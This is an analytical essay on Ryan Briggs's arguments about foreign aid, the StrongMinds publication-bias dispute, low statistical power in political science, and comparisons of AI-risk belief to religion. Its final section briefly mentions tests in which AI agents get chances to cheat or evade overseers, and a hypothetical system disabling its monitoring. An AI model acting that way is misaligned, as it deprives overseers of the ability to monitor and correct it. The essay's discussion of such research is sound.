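Briggs became an aid researcher because he feared that aid might do harm. Governments that have to tax their citizens need to keep records and build a working bureaucracy, and the citizens who pay tend to demand something in return. Oil money lets a government avoid all this, and aid might do the same. Donors can also hire away a government's best staff and overload the rest with reporting requirements.

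He set out the evidence in a forum post. Early studies compared countries at a single point in time and often found worse government where there was more aid, but this may be because donors send aid to badly governed places. Studies that follow the same countries over many years are better, though still far from experiments. One by Sarah Blodgett Bermeo found that aid made autocracies less likely to democratize during the Cold War, and that this effect has mostly disappeared since. Sam Jones and Finn Tarp, in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, found a small positive effect, mainly from steady funding for governance.

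On whether anyone should believe these results, Briggs answered, "A little?" His best guess was that aid has helped or hurt politics in particular countries, but that its average effect today is very small. He was annoyed that well-known philosophers had deferred to the economist Angus Deaton, who argues that aid does harm. Briggs thought Deaton's case rested on hunches like those Briggs himself had had as an undergraduate.

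One reader offered Somaliland as a counterexample. It received about $100,000 in official aid between 1991 and 2016 and became fairly peaceful and democratic, while neighboring Somalia received more than $13 billion and did not. Briggs found the case fascinating. The comparison covers only two countries, though, and they differed in much besides aid.

A more awkward objection was that researchers measure things like democracy very imprecisely, so a study could easily miss real harm. Briggs replied that he wasn't relying only on studies that found nothing, because Jones and Tarp had found a positive effect. But he also said he wasn't sure he believed in that effect, and without it the objection is strong. In the comments, posting as ryancbriggs, he wrote that he was claiming only that we lack good evidence of harm, and that we don't have good evidence that aid is harmless either.

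The studies also cover only official aid, mostly grants and cheap loans from governments and bodies like the World Bank, so they provide little evidence about the private charities that EAs usually fund. Briggs said most researchers worry less about these charities, partly because the sums are small next to a government's budget. *The effects of aid on political outcomes*, a review of aid projects run by charities, points out that such projects could even improve politics, since people with more money depend less on favors from politicians.

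His own research on elections made him warier of this kind of evidence. He had expected aid to win votes for presidents, and in Ghana he did find that new electricity connections helped the incumbent. In another study, aid either made no difference or seemed to reduce the president's support. He told In Pursuit of Development that he increasingly doubted that regressions could detect such effects, even when researchers do everything right.

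### The StrongMinds dispute

The charity StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy in poor countries. HLI had recommended it, estimating that it did 9.4 times as much good per dollar as giving poor people cash. When another forum user argued that StrongMinds shouldn't yet be a top charity, HLI researcher Joel McGuire defended the evidence in *Evaluating StrongMinds* (2023). The estimate relied on a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Briggs couldn't find the usual plots of those results and asked to see them.

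One of these, a funnel plot, shows each study as a dot, positioned by the size of the effect it found and by its precision, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies are imprecise, so their dots should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average. If small studies with disappointing results never get published, one of the lower corners will be empty, and the average of the remaining dots will be too high.

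An Egger regression draws a line through the dots:

effect found = *a* + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures a study's imprecision. If *b* is near zero, precise and imprecise studies find similar effects on average. If *b* is well above zero, less precise studies find bigger effects, which is what publication bias would produce. Suppose that studies with a standard error of 0.1 find an average effect of 0.15, and studies with a standard error of 0.3 find 0.45. Then *b* is 1.5 and *a* is zero, so the line predicts that a perfectly precise study would find no benefit, even though the plain average suggests a decent one. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) had used a correction based on this idea a few months before the dispute.

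Another forum user, Gregory Lewis, found HLI's spreadsheet and made the plots himself, and the one for therapy was lopsided. McGuire then posted cleaner versions. The therapy plot still showed signs of publication bias, while the plot for cash transfers looked much as it should. Briggs thought the line for therapy suggested a true effect of about zero, though he wasn't sure he believed it. McGuire replied that the figure was smaller than the original estimate but not zero, and Briggs conceded that he had only judged the plot by eye. He was equally bothered that HLI had made strong claims about where people should give without publishing a routine check.

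McGuire accepted that he should have looked into publication bias properly. He then applied dozens of corrections to both sets of studies and reported that about half of them made therapy look better compared with cash. The harshest correction cut therapy's advantage from 9.4 times to 3.1 times. Lewis objected that many of these results couldn't be right, because a correction for publication bias shouldn't raise an estimate when the plot shows that small studies have inflated it.

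Lewis also noticed that McGuire had measured each correction against a different starting point. McGuire had run the corrections on simpler models than the one behind HLI's recommendation. One of these, a random-effects average, put the effect of therapy at 0.5 standard deviations. A fixed-effect average, which gives small studies much less weight, put it at 0.2. One correction lowered this to 0.19, which McGuire counted as a 5 percent reduction, although 0.19 is less than half of the random-effects figure. McGuire thought the fixed-effect method unsuitable because the studies differed so much. Briggs, writing as ryancbriggs, defended it as a reasonable choice when there may be publication bias, because such bias inflates both averages but inflates the random-effects one more.

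Lewis and Briggs made the stronger case. They showed that the evidence was much less reliable than the recommendation suggested. They didn't show that therapy fails to help, and lopsided plots can have innocent causes, such as small trials delivering more intensive treatment. HLI later systematically reviewed StrongMinds and a similar charity, and *HLI public response to Unjournal evaluation* answers two anonymous reviewers of the November 2024 version.

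### Studies that can't find what they look for

Briggs, Arel-Bundock and colleagues found similar problems across Briggs's own discipline in a 2026 *Journal of Politics* paper on statistical power. Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists. They collected more than 16,000 tests from about 2,000 articles and treated the average effect reported in each research area as the true effect. The median test had about 10 percent power, so it would miss an effect of that size about nine times out of ten. Only about one test in ten reached the usual target of 80 percent.

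When a test with low statistical power finds an effect, chance has usually inflated the estimate. In the 2022 version of the paper, the typical statistically significant estimate was about three times the average effect for its area, and 15 percent of the significant estimates pointed in the wrong direction. The team also asked 131 specialists in political science methods how common adequate power was, and on average they guessed that 43 percent of studies reached 80 percent power.

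Wang, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Science*, dispute the method. They asked whether studies could detect effects of a conventional "medium" size, and by that standard median power in political science is above 80 percent. They agree that power is low for small effects. One of their objections is that an area may contain real effects in opposite directions, which cancel out and leave an average too close to zero for any study to be expected to detect. Arel-Bundock and colleagues had multiplied every average by five and still found that a third of tests had less than 50 percent power, but this doesn't answer the objection, because an average very close to zero stays small when multiplied by five. So the 10 percent figure may well be too low, by an amount that depends on how big the effects in political science really are.

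If tests have so little power, most should produce null results, meaning they find no statistically significant effect. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to read 101,475 political science articles from 156 journals, after checking that it outperformed trained graduate students at the task. Among the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94 percent of abstracts reported a statistically significant finding, and only 1.7 percent reported nothing but null results.

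To work out how many null results to expect, they assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that average power is 25 percent, and that 5 percent of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance:

share of null results = 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

A study that runs five independent tests would then get only null results about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). They estimate that only about 4 percent of such studies lead to a published abstract that mentions a null result. The abstracts can't show whether journals reject these studies or authors never submit them.

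This estimate depends on the low power figure. With 80 percent power and the other assumptions unchanged, fewer than 1 percent of five-test studies would find no significant results, so the 1.7 percent in the journals would not be surprising. But about nine in ten studies would then have mixed results, and only 18 percent of abstracts mention any null result. Either way, many null results are being left out. If power is that high, though, much of the omission could come from authors using a short abstract for their main findings.

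Articles whose authors had registered their plans in advance reported null results more often, with 6.3 percent reporting only null results and 39 percent at least one. Briggs and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove registration is the cause, since researchers who choose to register may already have been more willing to report null results.

### AI's place in effective altruism

On the podcast in April 2023, Briggs said, without giving figures, that most of EA's money goes to global health. He said that talk of an AI utopia or dystopia "gets overplayed" because it is more fun to discuss than bed nets. In a separate comment, ryancbriggs reported that of 962 jobs on the job board of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization, 308 were in global health and development, 161 in AI and 105 in preventing pandemics. He acknowledged that it was hard to say how this related to funding. Job counts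 are a poor guide to funding because bed nets cost a lot but require few staff, while research money goes mostly to salaries.

The job count dates from April 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show whether global health still receives most of the money in 2026. The claim about attention is also easier to defend for 2023 than for 2026, because AI has since become a much larger public issue.

Briggs thought 80,000 Hours and others were wrong to push longtermism so hard, because it puts some people off and most projects on AI or pandemics can be justified without it. He is right that the case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on future generations. If AI might kill most people alive today, that is reason enough to work on preventing it. This reasoning still assumes that the danger is real, and Briggs had questioned the most dramatic version of that claim in "The AI Messiah".

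## Comparisons of AI-risk belief to religion, 2008 to 2026

People compared AI-risk belief to religion before Briggs did, and others have done so since. Some use the comparison to explain where the belief came from, some to explain what it does for the people who hold it, and some to argue that it is false. An explanation of the belief's history or the comfort it gives can be correct whether or not the belief is true.

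### Before 2022

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings on the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated from this world, longed for a new, heavenly one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found similar hopes in futurists who disliked the limits of the body and expected to move their minds into machines, though they relied on evolution rather than God to bring this about. Geraci's examples, as he and Robinson later explained, were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

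Geraci's futurists looked forward to the change and thought that evolution guaranteed paradise, whereas in Briggs's scenario people must prepare or die. Geraci's study therefore fits people who are eager for AI much better than people who fear it. Many people are still eager for it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology repairs the world, extends the body's life and frees the mind from the body.

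Two years after his first article, Geraci wrote in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that such beliefs "are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". Comparing old and new texts is a sensible way to support this claim about origin, but it can't show whether a computer could run a human mind.

Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, found these tendencies far beyond Judaism and Christianity. His cases include religious movements, revolutionary socialism and fascism.

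But Hughes drew a different lesson from the comparison than Briggs did. In his view, millenarian habits of thought can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk, and can make them fatalistic about preventing it. He wanted people to know these biases so that they could separate well-grounded estimates from cultural baggage. Someone who finds such a bias in their own thinking has a reason to recheck their estimate, but not yet a reason to lower it, because the bias might have made it too low.

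Maciej Cegłowski, who writes the blog Idle Words, came closer to Briggs's argument in a Zagreb talk, *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked the audience to imagine strangers in funny robes who say that a UFO will visit in two years and that humanity must get ready. After an hour their case seems airtight, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you would conclude from experience that they are a cult. Cegłowski called this the outside view. He meant something a little different from Briggs, because he looked for signs that the people themselves were unreliable instead of counting failed prophecies as Briggs did.

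He then called belief in superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) a form of religion. He argued that believers imagine building something with God's powers instead of starting with God, so "even committed atheists can rationalize their way into the comforts of faith". He counted four ways a superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal, including rebuilding the dead from other people's memories of them.

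This is mostly a claim about what the belief does for believers, and it is a good reason to suspect that the hope of immortality is wishful thinking. It explains the fear less well, since few people find it comforting to expect that a machine will kill them. Cegłowski answered that believers get to be heroes, because nothing matters more than their work if the fate of the universe depends on AI. That may well be why some people stay in the field, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since an emergency room doctor can also enjoy feeling important while treating people who are really ill.

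Cegłowski also objected to the arguments themselves. He said that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, so being much more intelligent than another creature doesn't guarantee control over it. Whether objections like this are right doesn't depend on whether people who worry about AI sound religious. He offered the comparison with cults to listeners who still found the case for AI risk persuasive, and it is most useful to those who know they can't judge the technical arguments.

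### Climate warnings, cults and a "secular religion"

After Briggs's post, a student of philosophy and religion used the comparison in an EA Forum essay to argue that climate change should have priority over AI, though the student didn't deny that AI was a risk. The student disagreed with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) in the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI and about 0.1 percent from climate change. The student thought climate scientists had earned more trust than AI researchers. Of 17 early climate models, all had correctly projected warming, and ten had got the amount about right. AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much. Japan, for instance, put $850 million into a project for intelligent computers that ended in 1992 with few results.

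The essay has two weaknesses. First, those AI researchers' failure to build capable machines on time is a poor guide to whether such machines would be safe once built. Second, Ord accepts that the climate models were right about warming, but his 0.1 percent is an estimate of whether warming will destroy humanity's future, and the models' record hardly bears on that. A reader asked about the nineteenth-century scientist who first proposed the greenhouse effect, long before anyone had seen the planet warm. He had no track record either, but he had a theory that others could check.

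The student was more candid than most writers on this subject. They were 95 percent confident that AI predictions parallel religious narratives and that this should make the predictions at least somewhat less credible, but they were unsure about the harder question of how much less.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) was much less cautious in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of AI a moral panic and asked what testable hypothesis lay behind it. He suggested that some AI builders advertise their guilt to make their work look important, and that some safety experts worry because they are paid to. He compared the rest of those who fear AI to California's cults, including Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family.

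Andreessen invests in technology companies, so readers could question his motives just as easily. In the same essay, he promised every child an infinitely patient and knowledgeable AI tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love", and he called developing AI a moral obligation. This meets only half of Briggs's definition of a messianic claim, because Andreessen promised a kind of heaven but did not claim that people would perish if they failed to prepare.

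In 2026 Andreessen made the comparison again after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, he wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Most advocates of AI safety condemned the attack. Whether a warning has inspired violence is a serious question, but the answer doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

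Religion News Service was reporting mainly on an idea that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced in 2023. Their acronym TESCREAL covers a bundle of futuristic movements that includes transhumanism (the project of overcoming human limits through technology), effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls the bundle a secular religion and says it has shaped all the major AI companies. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith and took up transhumanism, which filled what they have called "a religion-shaped hole". They now describe themself as an apostate.

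Torres uses the comparison to explain where these beliefs came from and why they appeal to people, but does not conclude that AI is safe. Torres expects the race to build AI that matches people at every task to end in human extinction, and thinks the religion makes AI dangerous because its believers are building it. Andreessen also describes a kind of religion but comes to the opposite conclusion about the danger, so neither of them can be judging the danger by the resemblance alone.

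Critics usually object that the bundle is too broad. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that it is highly polemical and ignores the strands of AI's history that don't fit. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan thinks it is dishonest to group Andreessen with their own community. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Torres answers that these are disputes within one family, and Brennan acknowledges some overlap.

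Brennan's argument is stronger. Readers can infer very little about a person's beliefs about AI risk from a category that includes both people who want to halt AI and people who want to speed it up, even though rival sects can belong to one religion. The category is more useful for tracing who funded and influenced whom.

Essayists keep making lighter versions of the comparison. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, Freddie deBoer describes people sitting around waiting for "the AI rapture", and he distrusts anyone's belief that they happen to live at the most important time in history. This is a fair warning about vanity, but some generations have lived through enormous changes, and the people who noticed were not vain to do so.

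### Where Briggs fits

Briggs argued mainly about whether AI-risk belief is true, and he relied on the record of similar claims rather than on the belief's origins. His remarks about religious communities, and later about cultures steeped in messianism, do concern its origins. He said almost nothing about what the belief does for believers, and he never argued that fear of AI consoles them.

Briggs's tone is also unusual, because he wrote as a member of the movement and an admirer of religion, and he assumed that the people he disagreed with were sincere. This made it easier for them to answer him, and several did so at length. Cegłowski, by contrast, was trying to warn his audience against an idea, Andreessen accuses people of bad faith, and Torres writes as someone who left the movement.

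Researchers could test the claim about the origin of AI-risk belief by asking the same people about the end times and about AI. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed people in several countries about threats to humanity in general, but not about AI. If people who expect the Last Judgment also worried more about AI, that would give some support to Geraci's and Briggs's view of where the worry comes from, but it would not change the chance that an AI system escapes human control.

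### Apocalypse and extinction

The historian Thomas Moynihan gives a reason to doubt that AI risk belongs with religious prophecy. In a 2020 book, he argued that human extinction is a modern idea, very different from apocalypse. In an apocalypse, God judges everyone and justice wins, which completes the moral order of the universe. Extinction ends that order because the universe carries on without the only creatures who care about justice. God also decides when the apocalypse comes, whereas only people can prevent their own extinction.

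If this is right, Briggs's count of failed prophecies includes prophecies of divine judgment, which differ in kind from predictions of extinction by natural or technical causes. Predictions of extinction by such causes have a much shorter history, and a short run of failures can't justify a probability very close to zero.

However, the distinction covers only part of the class Briggs described. His class consists of claims with two outcomes, ruin and heaven on earth, and only ruin resembles extinction as Moynihan describes it. The idea that people can avert the disaster isn't purely modern either, since "avertive" religious movements share it.

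Moynihan has since qualified his view. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he lists likenesses to religion that he finds striking, and unlike Geraci, he finds them among people who fear AI as well as among enthusiasts. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham worried about a God of unlimited power whom no moral rule could bind. They distinguished what God had chosen to do from the far wider range of things God could do, which Moynihan compares to the distinction researchers now draw between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He also sees precursors of the enthusiasts in the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval Christians who thought that people became divine by throwing off moral restraint.

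He turns to an argument between two German philosophers to decide what follows from such ancestry. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was only Christian hope in disguise, and so people had no right to present it as a product of reason. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea had its own source. As the expected end of the world failed to come, people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries that built on one another. Blumenberg thought this idea was sound, but that people later made the mistake of stretching it to answer a question Christianity had taught them to ask, about the purpose of all history.

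Moynihan thinks AI may endanger humanity, and says the religious echoes of AI risk don't make the danger any less real. He distrusts the hope that an aligned superintelligence would bring history to a perfect and permanent conclusion, and now suspects he overreached in a similar way at the end of his own book.

The claim that getting AI right will end all our problems sounds like a promise from scripture, and it is the part of the story to doubt. The worry that a system may do things its makers can't stop is an ordinary engineering concern that needs no theology. Briggs took nearly the same position when he wrote that he remained skeptical of messianic claims but that nobody should be complacent about AI.

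### What past false alarms can prove

In 2024, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously replied to the simpler historical argument that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be fine. The blogger called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried hard to find a version that worked.

If the example is meant to prove that worried people can be wrong, everybody knew that already. If it is meant to remind people of a long list of silly panics, somebody has to show that such panics are more common than dangers people ignored for too long, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline, and the blogger doubted that anyone had. An example also proves less when the person offering it went looking for it, since anyone who searches history for a false alarm will find one. The blogger applied the same standard to a favorite story on their own side, about the physicist Ernest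 Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The critic Alan Jacobs made a similar point in notes on Andreessen's essay, which had cited an online archive of old panics about technology. Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where they appeared in the archive. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, also takes up the stock examples of prophets of doom. One example is a warning that machines would put textile workers out of work, which happened to a great many of them. Even coffee is a bad example of a mistaken warning, because kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.

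Some warnings are hard to classify as right or wrong. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), thinkers across the West suddenly began to worry after the First World War that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and ended with two atomic bombs. By a strict standard the warning was a false alarm, because civilization survived, but governments that had dismissed it would have been badly mistaken.

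Briggs's argument is better than the one about coffee because he pointed to a whole class of claims with no successes, rather than a single failure. Still, the lack of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. No god-like being has ever arrived, and that one fact makes every earlier announcement of an arrival false, however many there were. Before 1903, every prediction that people were about to fly in powered airplanes had also failed. The number of failures showed how much people wanted to fly, but anyone who wanted to know how close they were had to look at engines and wings.

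Cegłowski's talk opens in 1945, when somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos could have dismissed the fear because prophecies of the world ending in fire had a terrible record of coming true. They did better by working out the physics, and they found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski said they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands AI well enough to make a comparable calculation, which is the best excuse for relying on track records instead.

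### What has changed since 2022

Cegłowski complained in 2016 that AI risk was like string theory, fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was largely fair at the time and still partly fair when Briggs wrote, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is no longer fair, because companies now run AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and researchers can give such an agent a goal and a chance to cheat or evade its overseers, then record what it does.

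Results of this kind are evidence about AI itself. People who give no weight to prophecies, or to the opinions of effective altruists, can read the results and judge the methods. The results also partly answer Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, since an agent that never cheated under careful testing would count against the fear. They bear on earlier steps in the argument, such as whether capable systems follow their makers' intentions, but they don't show that an AI will become god-like or that everyone will die.

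Warnings from people who work on AI are a different kind of evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. He thought the warning's reach and the political climate were new, but the argument was not obviously so.

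Briggs's rule would discount this almost entirely. Former OpenAI researchers who were worried about safety, many of them with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic, so the company probably attracts people who were already concerned. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be mistaken, and agreement among colleagues who have read the same arguments is not independent evidence.

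The rule goes too far if it also leads people to ignore what insiders have seen. An engineer who reports that a particular system disabled its monitoring on a particular day is describing an event that others can check in the logs, whereas a priest who says that God exists is giving an opinion that a parishioner can't check.
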